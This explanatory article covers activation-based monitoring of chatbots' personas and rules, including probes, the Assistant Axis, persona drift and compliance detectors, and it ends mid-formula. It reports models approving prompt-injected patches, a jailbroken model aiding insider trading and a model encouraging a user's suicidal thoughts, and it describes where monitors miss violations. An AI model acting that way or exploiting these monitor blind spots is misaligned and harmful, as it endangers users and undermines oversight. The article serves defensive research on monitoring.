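# Using a Language Model's Own Activations to Monitor and Enforce Its Persona and Rules

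## What it means to monitor a model through its own activations

Activation monitoring means supervising a language model by reading the numbers it computes while it writes. A company that deploys a chatbot usually gives it a persona and some rules, and wants to know whether each answer keeps to both before the user sees it. The company can have another model review the text. An activation monitor instead runs a very small classifier over vectors that the chatbot has already computed in producing each word, and flags the answer if the result crosses a set threshold.

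### From tokens to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. Each run through the network is called a forward pass. Most current chat models are transformers, a design whose inner workings *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes in some detail. A lookup table first turns each token into a vector, called its embedding. A stack of layers (96 in GPT-3) then revises the vector. An "unembedding" step converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token, and the softmax function rescales the scores into probabilities.

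Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network, the MLP, works on each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in. If $x_i^{(l)}$ is the vector for token $i$ at the start of layer $l$, then, leaving aside some rescaling,

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

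This running vector is the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all the layers communicate through it. Here, an activation is the vector the model has computed at one layer for one token. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) reports that this vector typically holds between 3,000 and 8,000 numbers in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

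A model's activations should be useful for monitoring because, if the model is about to refuse a request or continue speaking like a pirate, some information about that must pass through the residual stream before the words appear. Experiments are needed to show whether a simple classifier can detect this information, and whether it is detecting the information itself or something merely correlated with it.

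### Why the reading costs almost nothing

The model already computes its activations to generate text, so the monitor only has to copy one vector per token and do a little arithmetic on it. For a vector of 4,096 numbers, a linear score takes about 8,000 operations, while a model with 7 billion parameters needs roughly 14 billion to process the token.

Measurements support this. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, timed the capture of one layer's activations in a 7-billion-parameter model whose forward pass took about 26 milliseconds. The delay was too small to measure with a single request and was 0.067% with eight requests at once. These figures cover only copying the activations, not running the classifier afterwards. At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built activation classifiers that detect requests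 for help with cyberattacks. They cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as using a language model for the same task. Google has since put such classifiers into its public Gemini models.

The usual alternative is a guard model, a separate language model trained to classify prompts or responses as allowed or not. It needs its own forward pass over the text. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) estimated in *When Do Model Internals Help?* that one such guard used about 760,000 times as much additional computation as a classifier attached to the model that was writing, though the guard was slightly more accurate. That ratio holds only if the monitor reuses the activations the model computed while writing. Someone who scores the text later, or who reads a different model's activations, has to run the whole text through a network again and loses most of the computational advantage. A company that rents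 a model through an interface that returns only text cannot read the model's activations.

### Three things called self-monitoring

"Self-monitoring" can refer to quite different arrangements. The main subject here is activation monitoring, in which a probe predicts some property from the model's activations. A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that a developer fits to labelled examples. Its score does not affect the model's answer unless someone acts on it. This is self-monitoring only in the sense that the activations come from the model being monitored.

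An operator can also ask the model whether it is still in character and how sure it is, on a scale from 0 to 9. The reply is generated text and may have little to do with the activations. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, compared such ratings with probes for the same states in eight models. The ratings barely tracked what the probes had measured before the question, and asking the question shifted the state. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) sets a stricter condition for a genuine self-report: the internal state must shape the description directly, without the model inferring that state from what it has already written.

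Finally, a second copy of the model can judge the text without using activations, as when a coding agent reviews its own patch. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models rate an action as safer and more correct when it appears in their own part of the conversation than when a user presents the same action. In one of their settings, this bias made a model five times more likely to approve a code patch that followed a prompt injection, a hostile instruction planted in the material the model was working on. Judges that started from a fresh conversation did better, but this requires processing the text again.

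### Persona and policy

A deployer may want to check an answer for both persona adherence and policy adherence, since an answer can easily have one without the other. Persona adherence means that the answer fits the character the deployer assigned, or the model's default Assistant character if the deployer assigned none. Policy adherence means that the deployer's written rules allow the answer.

A pharmacy chatbot might be told to speak as Mira, a cheerful helper who avoids medical jargon, and to follow a rule that only a pharmacist may advise on doses. Suppose a parent asks how much of a painkiller to give a small child. If the chatbot names a dose in Mira's warm, plain style, the answer passes the persona check but fails the policy check. A reply that referred the parent to the pharmacist in stiff clinical prose would pass the policy check but fail the persona check.

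Graders of role-playing models already distinguish between these failures. The scheme in *ARGUS* (2026), a framework for simulating users, has separate entries for a missed persona instruction, a broken hard constraint and a wrongly executed if-then policy, although it groups all three under "adherence". A model can also perform a task competently without following its persona. In one test from *AgentPersonaBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 had to fill the home screen of a new device for a person sceptical of social media. Both models used the interface without trouble but chose photo-sharing and public-feed apps.

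The examples needed to build a monitor depend on whether it measures persona or policy. A persona score is built from answers in and out of character, and *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links even the default Assistant persona to a direction in activation space. To score policy, the monitor's builder instead collects answers that follow a rule and answers that break it. Either score may not carry any information about the other.

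### A worked example

Suppose an activation had two numbers instead of several thousand. The pharmacy collects some answers that keep its rule and some that break it, runs each through the model, and records the activation at the last token. The activations average (2, 1) for the answers that keep the rule and (0, −1) for those that break it.

Subtracting the violating average from the adherent average gives (2, 2). This difference of means points from the violations towards the adherent answers. Dividing it by its length, 2.83, gives the direction, (0.707, 0.707), which has length one. The monitor scores a new answer by taking the dot product of the answer's activation with the direction, called the projection. The adherent average scores 2.12 and the violating average scores −0.707, so the halfway point, 0.707, can serve as the threshold.

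Now a new answer arrives with the activation (1, 0.5). Its score is

$$1 \times 0.707 + 0.5 \times 0.707 = 1.06,$$

which is above 0.707, so the answer passes. With the threshold at the midpoint, the procedure amounts to asking which average is closer. The new activation lies 1.12 from the adherent average and 1.80 from the violating one.

Real monitors do the same with longer vectors. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, score compliance with written rules this way, using a direction from as few as ten labelled pairs. As in the example, a higher score means closer adherence to the rules. Guard models generally use the opposite sign, so it is easy to invert a result by accident when comparing the two. Developers can also train the weights, as Kramár and colleagues do. For their simplest probe, they fit a weight vector to labelled examples and average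 its dot product with the activations over all the tokens of a text.

A projection measures an activation's position along one line and discards everything at right angles to it. For example, the activation (3, −1.5) also scores 1.06, although it is far from (1, 0.5) and fairly far from both averages. The monitor can therefore only be as specific as the contrast between the two sets of examples. If the violating answers also happened to be ruder or longer, the direction will partly reflect rudeness or length.

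### Thresholds, error rates and AUROC

Suppose the pharmacy tests its monitor on fourteen new answers that a person has labelled. The four violations score −1.4, −0.7, 0 and 0.9. Nine of the ten compliant answers score 1.06, 1.3, 1.5, 1.8, 2.0, 2.1, 2.3, 2.5 and 2.8, and the tenth is an outlier at −1.8. The monitor flags every answer that scores below the threshold. Its true positive rate is the share of violations it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of compliant answers it flags.

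| Threshold | Violations flagged (true positive rate) | Compliant answers flagged (false positive rate) |
|---|---|---|
| −1.8 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 0 of 10 (0%) |
| 0.707 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| 1.0 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| 1.4 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |

A threshold of 1.0 works better than the midpoint here because it catches the last violation without adding false alarms. The midpoint is often not the best choice, so developers usually set the threshold using a separate batch of labelled cases.

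AUROC summarises the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random violation looks more suspect than a random compliant case, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S^{+} > S^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^{+} = S^{-}),$$

where $S^{+}$ is the suspicion score of a violation and $S^{-}$ that of a compliant case. (In the pharmacy example suspicion is the projection with its sign reversed.) Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Four violations and ten compliant answers make 40 pairs. The violation looks worse in 36 of them, all except the four that involve the oddity, so the AUROC is 0.90.

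If the pharmacy can tolerate false alarms on only 5% of compliant answers, it must lower the threshold to −1.8, where the monitor catches nothing. Gao found the same problem with real activations, in a test of whether an AI agent would carry out instructions planted in a tool's output. One monitor reached an AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold set for 5% false alarms it detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator could accept.

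It is also hard to show that a monitor's false positive rate is low. By Gao's calculation, a developer needs at least 59 independent compliant cases to be 95% confident that any threshold keeps the rate within 5%, so the pharmacy's ten are far too few. The rate also depends on whether a case is a single check or a whole conversation. If a monitor wrongly flags 5% of individual checks and the checks are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in 40% of compliant conversations with ten checks each.

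### Where the methods came from

Linear probes were first used to understand image classifiers. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of a network and compared these probes to thermometers, which take readings at many points without affecting what they measure. In August 2023 Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, subtracted a language model's activations for the prompt "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the difference back in while the model wrote, which made the text more affectionate. Changing activations during generation to change behaviour is now called steering. Two months later Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, named the wider field and divided it into reading and control. Arditi,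 Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, then took the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless requests, and in each of 13 open chat models found a single direction on which refusal depended. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) later compared eleven kinds of refusal and found distinct directions for them. The directions for safety refusals lie closer to one another than to those for refusals over a missing ability or an unclear request.

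## Measuring whether a model keeps to its persona

Researchers can find a direction for a whole character using the same subtraction that gave them one for refusal. They have studied the default Assistant most closely. In January 2026, *The Assistant Axis* described a procedure for finding the Assistant's direction and reported tests on three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

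### Extracting the direction

A difference of means needs two sets of examples, and it is not obvious what to contrast with the Assistant. The researchers used as many other characters as they could. They listed 275 roles, including gamer, oracle and hive, and wrote five system prompts to bring out each one, with help from Claude Sonnet 4. They also wrote 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as one about people who take credit for others' work.

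1. The model answers every question under every system prompt, which gives 5 × 240 = 1,200 responses for each role.
2. A judge model, GPT-4.1 mini, sorts the responses into those fully in the role, those partly in it (the model still calls itself an AI) and those not in it at all. The researchers discard the last group. They keep a role only if one of the other two groups has at least ten responses.
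3. They average the residual-stream activations over all the tokens of the remaining responses. The average for the responses fully in role $k$ is its role vector, $r_k$.
4. The model answers the same 240 questions as itself, under four neutral system prompts and once with no system prompt. The average activation over these 1,200 responses is $\bar{a}_{\text{default}}$.
5. They subtract the mean of the role vectors from the default average. With $K$ role vectors, the result at each layer is

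$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k.$$

This vector is the Assistant Axis. A response with a high projection on it resembles the default Assistant, and one with a low projection resembles the average of the other characters. The Assistant and the other characters answer the same questions, so the subtraction should mostly cancel the effect of the topic. The judge's filter matters because models often refuse a role or only partly adopt it, and such responses would pull the average of the roles towards the Assistant.

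The full procedure takes more than 300,000 responses, but a developer can get nearly the same axis with far fewer. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) used 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions on Qwen3-32B. The resulting axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Two separate runs at the smaller size produced axes that matched each other about as closely, at 0.969.

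### What the position tracks

Without marking any of the role vectors as Assistant-like, the researchers also analyzed them with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The first component ran from roles such as bard, ghost and leviathan to evaluator, reviewer and consultant, with the default Assistant almost at the end. At the middle layer of each model, this component had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the Assistant Axis. The roles' positions along it were also similar across the three models, with correlations above 0.92 between every pair of models. Later components were less similar. The researchers still recommend the subtraction for other models because the first component may not always separate the Assistant from the other roles.

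Three stronger models played users to test how the position changes during a conversation. Each held 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. On average, the tested models stayed within the Assistant's range while they helped with code or writing. They moved well away from it in the therapy-like and philosophical conversations, whichever model played the user. In one case study, Llama 3.3 70B drifted gradually during a conversation with a simulated user in distress and ended by encouraging the user's suicidal thoughts.

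A model's position depends mostly on what the user has just written, although the word "drift" suggests that it slides further with every turn. A regression on an embedding of the latest user message (a vector that represents its meaning) explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the position of the next reply, but only 10% of the variance in the change from the previous reply. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation kept the models near the Assistant. The models moved away when users asked what it feels like to be an AI, confided something painful or wanted a passage in a particular literary voice. A low score may therefore reflect only the type of request, such as one for a ghost story, and an operator could predict much of the score from the user's text alone.

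A small experiment in *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) suggests that the information a model stores while writing its earlier replies has some influence on how it later describes itself. Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had come to describe itself as conscious, and shifted this stored information by about 15% along the Assistant Axis without changing the text. They then asked the model ten times who it was. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit, and a language model every time with it.

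An axis built in English may not suit users who write in another language. Yoo and colleagues rebuilt it in 31 languages, using machine translations that no person had checked. Similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili, and was generally lower for languages with less text on the web. Two separate extractions in Swahili agreed at 0.886, so random variation explains little of the Swahili result. Yoo and colleagues also projected the model's ordinary, role-free answers onto the English axis and compared them with a threshold calibrated for activation capping in English. On average, only the English answers were above it, so a monitor using that threshold would treat the typical ordinary answer in each of the other 30 languages as drift.

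### From a position to a verdict

A reply's position on the axis is somewhat correlated with harmful behaviour later in the conversation. The researchers who introduced the axis tested this by combining the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to produce 2,750 opening exchanges. They followed each opening with 440 different harmful requests, one at a time, and recorded how many the model answered harmfully. This rate tended to be higher when the opening reply lay further from the Assistant, and the correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52.

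Squaring those figures shows that the position accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation in the rates. Each rate is an average over 440 requests, and single replies vary much more than averages do, so the position must be an even weaker predictor of whether a single reply is harmful. The position predicts harm weakly because the projection discards directions in which the roles differ. For example, "angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the Assistant, yet the demon gave harmful answers more often.

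A high score is more informative than a low one, because openings close to the Assistant very rarely led to harmful answers, but it doesn't guarantee a safe answer. In another case study, a jailbreak had turned Qwen into an information broker who helped with insider trading. Ordinary how-to questions then brought its position back into the Assistant's range. When the user next asked about getting a fake passport, the model refused in only half of the reruns. An operator could reasonably use a low score to flag a conversation for closer review, but should not block a reply based on the score alone.

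### Following the score token by token

An average over a whole reply can hide a short lapse. A monitor can instead compute a separate projection for every token. If $v_k$ is the vector for persona $k$ and $a_t$ is the activation at token $t$, the score is

$$s_{k,t} = \frac{\langle v_k, a_t \rangle}{\lVert v_k \rVert}.$$

The scores for successive tokens form a time series. Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, tracked eight such series at once while models worked through exam questions, and called the combined signal a polylogue. They summarised each series by its average, standard deviation and final value, and counted how often the highest-scoring persona changed. Their personas were styles of reasoning, such as planner and verifier, so the study is only indirectly relevant to characters like Mira, the pharmacy's cheerful helper.

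The averaged curves looked plausible. The "interpreter", who restates the problem, scored highest at the start, and the "arbiter", who commits to an answer, scored highest at the end. In May 2026, Herrmann and colleagues published more demanding tests, with less encouraging results. They had another model label each paragraph with the persona it expressed, and checked how highly the projections ranked that persona. In two of the four models, the projections did worse than a ranking that put the most common labels first. The series of projections did help to predict whether the final answer would be correct, but not clearly better than projections onto random directions, so it is useful to plot a few random directions beside any persona plotted over time. When the researchers used the series to decide where to steer, accuracy rose in three models and fell from 53.0% to 38.5% in the fourth.

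Which tokens the monitor scores also matters. In a second experiment on the same conversation, Beckmann and Butlin held Qwen near the Assistant end only while it wrote its replies, and the scores on the user's messages hardly changed. They interpret this to mean that, while the model reads a message, the axis represents the user and not the model's own persona. The result comes from one model and one conversation, but it is a good reason to score only the tokens the model has written.

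Measuring a model's activations on text it didn't write raises a similar problem. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), researchers extracted the 275 role directions for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct and used them to score advice written by people. They warn that these scores reflect the model's activations while it reads advice rather than while it gives advice.

### Characters that a deployer assigns

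The Assistant Axis is the wrong measure for a character such as Mira, because the score improves as the model gets closer to the default Assistant. A model playing Mira well should be some distance from that default, and it will probably move back towards it as it loses the persona, which would raise its score.

Assigned characters fade in this way. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) gave seven models eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and Michael Scott, and ran each conversation for more than 100 rounds. The models became worse at keeping the character's knowledge and style, especially when the user gave them practical tasks. Their answers to a personality questionnaire also became more like those they gave with no character assigned. They refused more unsafe requests as the conversations went on, so the pharmacy's assistant might become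 more cautious as it sounds less like Mira. Luz de Araujo and colleagues scored only text, so the matching rise along the Assistant Axis is an inference.

Checking that the persona's description is still in the conversation would not catch the problem either. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes agents that held on to their identity less securely when their persona remained in the conversation but was no longer in the system prompt. One agent contradicted its persona outright in a single message and then returned to character, a lapse that an average over the conversation could easily miss.

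The pharmacy therefore needs a direction for Mira. It can average the model's activations over answers in which it plays her well, then subtract the average over out-of-character answers to the same questions. The default Assistant should not supply all of the out-of-character answers. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examined how Gemma 3 4B represents a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits an activation into separate components called features. All four characters kept a core of features associated with the Assistant. They also shared an "immersive" mode, and the later layers added features for each character's own subject, such as teaching or animals. Subtracting only the Assistant's average would leave the immersive part in the direction, and a pirate might score nearly as well as Mira.

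One remedy is to compare her with other characters. The researchers who worked with Olmo subtracted the mean of all the role vectors, $\bar{r}$, from each one:

$$v_k = \frac{r_k - \bar{r}}{\lVert r_k - \bar{r} \rVert}.$$

The most useful comparisons for Mira would be with similar personas, such as a cheerful helper who uses medical jargon or a plain-spoken helper who is curt.

A single direction may still be too crude to measure a persona. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) reports that one direction did not capture the full persona signal in three families of chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and that adding directions helped until there were about ten. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) describes a way to build a set of directions for one target persona and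 separate it from the content of the task. The method is meant to strengthen or weaken the persona during generation, but a monitor could use the same directions to score activations.

The best place to read an assigned role from a model's activations may be near the start of the answer. In *As X, Do Y* (2026), the contributions of the role and the task were easiest to separate at the last token of the prompt and the first few tokens of the reply. Elsewhere the role's influence was spread over the whole prompt. A reading at the start covers only how the answer begins, so a long answer would need further readings.

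There is little evidence that a monitor built for one assigned character would work in deployment. Some of the most direct comes from *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), which fine-tuned a model to behave in an "evil" way and found that projections onto an evil direction tracked how strongly its answers expressed that character. Successful jailbreaks that invoked the character also raised the projection, while direct malicious requests that failed left it near its usual level. Because the two groups also differed in whether the attack succeeded, the comparison does not isolate the persona. Mira's warmth and plain wording are also much subtler than evil. The pharmacy would have to test its own direction on new conversations, including ones in which the model gradually reverts from Mira to the Assistant.

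### Choosing the labels

A monitor learns the distinction in its labels, and "in character" can mean several things. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) distinguish between obeying a persona and being changed by it. They stopped 40 short stories and scripts partway through and had six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play the characters from there. For each choice with consequences, a judge model rated how forcefully the character should act, given the persona, without seeing what the character did. The five-step scale ran from giving way to crossing a line by threat, theft or similar means. They also reran each choice without the persona, leaving the model only the character's name, location and factual memories.

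The characters acted within the range their persona called for in 80% to 86% of choices, depending on the model. But the persona visibly changed the outcome, and kept it within that range, in only 7% to 18%. For GPT-5.5 the choices divided like this:

| | Same force without the persona | Different force without the persona |
|---|---|---|
| Action fits the persona | 69% | 17% |
| Action does not fit the persona | 6% | 8% |

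So about four-fifths of the fitting actions were as forceful as what GPT-5.5 did with no persona. A developer who labelled all of them "in character" could get a probe that mainly recognises the model's ordinary behaviour. Examples in which removing the persona changes the answer would make better training material. The scale measures only forcefulness, so it would miss most of what makes Mira distinctive. For her, the pharmacy should compare wording and tone with and without the persona.

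Asking the model about its character is a poor substitute for observing its choices. Zhang and colleagues interviewed the characters during the stories, and the answers matched their personas closely, with average scores between 87 and 96 out of 100. These scores did not predict how much the persona changed a character's choices (rank correlations between −0.22 and 0.09). One character affirmed in every interview that she put her own supremacy above morality, but when her persona called for force, she backed down, just as the model did without the persona.

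In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) used questions of this kind to measure drift in coding agents. They copied the state of a long, real coding session at 12 points and asked each copy something personal, such as its favourite programming language. They discarded each copy afterwards so the questions could not affect the session. A judge scored the answers from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully Assistant-like), and the researchers compared these scores with those for answers given after filler text of the same length. In 17 of 23 models, the coding session lowered the score by at least 0.30 points. Drift often began early, appearing after a single step in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by the 25th in Sonnet 4.6, though Opus 4.1 showed none in 1,500 steps. Among newer models, Opus 5 lost 1.20 points and GPT-6 lost almost nothing.

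Differences in method may explain why this seems to conflict with the finding that coding keeps models close to the Assistant. That finding came from activations recorded while models answered coding questions, in conversations of at most 15 turns. Ding and colleagues asked personal questions after much longer sessions. Most of their 23 models were also continuing a transcript that a Claude model had written, so some of the shift may be imitation. The behaviour they count as drift is often harmless. For example, a model loses points for naming Python as its favourite language when it would earlier have denied having preferences, though many deployers would not mind.

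The measured drift also depended on the judge. Across 57 sessions with Claude Sonnet 5, the main judge's scores fell by an average of 0.17 points. With five judges from different model families, the average change ranged from a drop of that size to a rise of 0.12, although their scores agreed on which models drifted more. A probe trained on one judge's labels would reflect that judge's criteria for the Assistant.

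Ding and colleagues also compared their scores with the Assistant Axis directly. After part of a coding session, they pushed Qwen 3 32B's activations back towards the Assistant end of the axis at one layer, with increasing strength. The projection onto the axis recovered, but the judge's score fell by 0.24 points. They did not check whether the push had damaged the model's fluency, which might account for some of the fall. Still, an operator who watched only the projection would have seen a recovery while the judge's score was falling.

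## Building a monitor for written rules

Answers are easier to label for a written rule than for a persona, because a rule states a condition that an answer either meets or fails. Two pharmacists might disagree about whether a reply sounds like Mira, but they would usually agree on whether it recommends a dose. The developer still has to turn the rule into a score that a program can compute from activations. Published methods do this with example texts that follow or break the rule, a statistical description of normal compliant answers, or a logical formula that combines detectors for smaller pieces of behaviour. The developer then needs separate tests to check whether the score depends on the rule at all.

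### A direction from labelled pairs

The pharmacy's two-number monitor used the simplest construction, a difference of means. In August 2026, Sadhu and colleagues published a full-scale version, the Internal Compliance Score. Each text they score states a rule and then describes a case, such as a company that kept personal data for 400 days when the rule allowed 90. Their 20 domains include data protection, healthcare privacy and the content policies of online platforms. The procedure for each domain is as follows.

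1. Collect pairs of texts, one describing a case that keeps the rule and the other a case that breaks it. Reserve 40% of the pairs for finding the direction, 20% for choosing the layer, 20% for setting the threshold and 20% for the final test.
2. Run the texts through the model and record the residual-stream activation at the last token, at every layer.
3. Compute the difference of means at each layer $\ell$ from the averages for the adherent texts, $\bar{a}_\ell^{+}$, and the violating ones, $\bar{a}_\ell^{-}$:

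$$\hat{d}_\ell = \frac{\bar{a}_\ell^{+} - \bar{a}_\ell^{-}}{\lVert \bar{a}_\ell^{+} - \bar{a}_\ell^{-} \rVert}.$$

4. Project the texts reserved for choosing the layer onto $\hat{d}_\ell$ at every layer, and keep the layer with the highest AUROC.
5. Set the threshold at that layer with the texts reserved for it, then run the final test once.

Sadhu and colleagues describe the score as needing only ten labelled pairs, but that counts only the pairs used to find the direction. Averaged over the domains, AUROC was 0.888 with two pairs, 0.939 with ten and 0.947 with twenty, and it made little difference which ten they drew. The main result, 0.952, used the full 40% share, which is 200 pairs in the largest domains. The ten-pair test also kept the full sets for choosing the layer and threshold, up to 100 pairs each, so a pharmacy with ten pairs in total could not repeat it. The pharmacy could save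 some labelling by borrowing a layer from related rules, since using one layer for all 20 domains lowered AUROC by less than 0.01.

Logistic regression, which fits the weights by optimisation, did as well as the difference of means or slightly better at every size from 2 to 200 pairs. The main advantage of the difference of means is that a developer can recompute it in seconds, with no training settings to choose.

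The 0.952 was measured on written case descriptions, many based on enforcement records, and a chatbot's own replies are harder to score. Sadhu and colleagues also scored several replies to the same prompt and used a program to check which ones followed the prompt's instructions, such as those about format. The AUROC on these replies was only 0.62. The pharmacy should therefore build its pairs from the model's actual answers.

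The two answers in a pair should be as similar as possible except in whether they follow the rule. *AASE* (2026), a framework from Google, uses such pairs to separate the signal a developer wants from topic and style. Its component for company policies, Activation Policy Compliance, reached AUROCs of 0.97 to 1.00 on three policies, and the probe itself added 0.002 milliseconds. Three policies are a small test, but the pairing is easy to copy. For the dosing rule, both answers could reply to the same parent in the same friendly tone and at about the same length, but one would name a dose and the other would send the parent to the pharmacist.

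### Distance from compliant answers

If a pharmacy's logs contain thousands of acceptable answers but hardly any violations, it could describe the acceptable answers statistically and flag any answer that lies far from them. Rachmil, Betser and colleagues applied this idea to written policies in a paper for the AI conference AAAI 2026, which Papernotes summarises in *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs*.

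Ordinary distance is a poor measure here because compliant answers vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose again that an activation has two numbers and that compliant answers average (2, 1). The two numbers vary independently, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An answer at (5, 1) is 3 away from the average, which is only 1.5 standard deviations. An answer at (2, 2.5) is only 1.5 away, but that is 3 standard deviations, so it is more suspicious.

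Whitening makes this correction in every direction at once. From the activations $x_1, \dots, x_N$ of compliant answers at one layer, the developer computes the mean and the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary together:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-\mu)(x_i-\mu)^{\top}.$$

A whitening matrix $W$, chosen so that $W^{\top}W = \Sigma^{-1}$, rescales the space until compliant answers vary equally in all directions. The violation score of a new answer $x$ is the length of its rescaled vector:

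$$s = \lVert W(x-\mu) \rVert_2.$$

In the example $W$ multiplies the first number by 0.5 and the second by 2, which gives the scores 1.5 and 3.

With real activations, the covariance matrix usually has no inverse. A hundred examples can vary along at most 99 directions, while an activation in Qwen2.5-7B holds 3,584 numbers. The developer therefore keeps only the first $K$ principal components $u_j$ of the compliant answers, each with variance $\lambda_j$, and computes

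$$s = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac{\langle u_j,\, x-\mu\rangle^2}{\lambda_j}}.$$

Papernotes reports results as F1, the harmonic mean of the share of violations caught and the share of flags that are correct. F1 stayed between 72.4% and 76.7% as $K$ went from 10 to 50, so the exact value of $K$ matters little in this range. Because the score uses only those $K$ directions, it does not measure anything a violation changes outside them.

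Companies often have dozens of policies, so Rachmil and colleagues group them into categories and fit $\mu$ and $W$ separately for each. GPT-4.1 writes prompts for every rule, with one compliant and one violating answer to each, and checks the results. The researchers compute $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ from the compliant answers only, but they need some violating answers too, because they choose the layer and the threshold using a small set of both kinds. When a new answer arrives, the program picks the category whose activations are most similar to the answer's and flags the answer if $s$ exceeds the threshold.

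They set that threshold to maximize the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. This gives a percentage point of false alarms the same weight as a percentage point of missed violations, so most flags could be wrong if only one answer in a hundred breaks a rule. A pharmacy that can accept false alarms on 5% of compliant answers should set its threshold by that limit instead.

On DynaBench, a benchmark of conversations between users and AI agents under company policies, the monitor reached an F1 of 75.6% with 100 examples per category. Using 750 raised it only to 79.1%. In the same tests, scoring each answer took 0.03 to 0.05 seconds when the monitor used the activations of the model being monitored.

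For the best model, Qwen2.5-7B, the Papernotes summary lists an F1 of 86.0% in its main results, which follow the revised paper, and 82.2% in a comparison with other outlier detectors. The difference between models was larger, as the same procedure reached only 66.8% with Mistral-7B. A deployer who wants to monitor the model it already runs cannot switch to one whose activations suit the procedure better.

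A monitor can also compare a new activation directly with stored examples, without using a mean and covariance. *kNNGuard* (Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan, 2026) uses a bank of 50 safe and unsafe prompts. For each new prompt, it finds the nearest stored activations at several layers, checks their labels, and combines the result with a similar comparison of text embeddings. Building a bank takes less than ten seconds, and moving to a new subject requires only a new bank. Nearest neighbours can also handle violations that form several separate clusters, which a single line through activation space may miss. But kNNGuard classifies users' prompts as unsafe, off-topic or adversarial, so the pharmacy would have to fill the bank with answers instead and test whether 50 are enough to separate an answer that gives a dose from one that only discusses the medicine.

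### Rules assembled from smaller detectors

All these methods need new examples for each new rule. GAVEL (Rozenfeld et al., ICLR 2026) separates the detectors from the rules, so a developer can often change a rule without retraining. Its detectors identify "cognitive elements", which are small pieces of behaviour or subject matter such as threatening someone, telling the user to click a link, or discussing payment tools. The researchers defined 23 of these elements and used AND and OR to combine them into nine rules.

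To train the detectors, they had GPT-4.1 write short texts for each element and used 300 samples per element. Running a threatening sentence through the monitored model gave weak signals for "threaten", so they had the model rewrite each text with the instruction "Think about ⟨c⟩ while revising the following: ⟨s⟩", where c is the element's name and s is the text. They recorded activations only while the model wrote its revision.

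At each token, Rozenfeld and colleagues joined the attention outputs of a block of middle and later layers, from about the 13th to the 26th. In Mistral-7B, this gives a vector of 57,344 numbers, 4,096 from each of 14 layers. A small recurrent network, with three layers of 256 units, processes these vectors in segments of five tokens. It outputs a separate probability for each element, so one token can count both as a threat and as talk about taxes. Each training text illustrates a single element, but the network still recognised combinations. In 54% of the malicious conversations it detected, some tokens had several elements active at once. The researchers set the cut-offs with further data, including 50 misuse conversations for each of the nine kinds of violation.

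Their rule against phishing, in which a message tricks people into clicking a harmful link or giving up private details, reads:

```
refuse if task:creating_content AND
  (directive:click OR directive:grant
   OR directive:personal_information)
```

As a formula over numbered elements, this becomes

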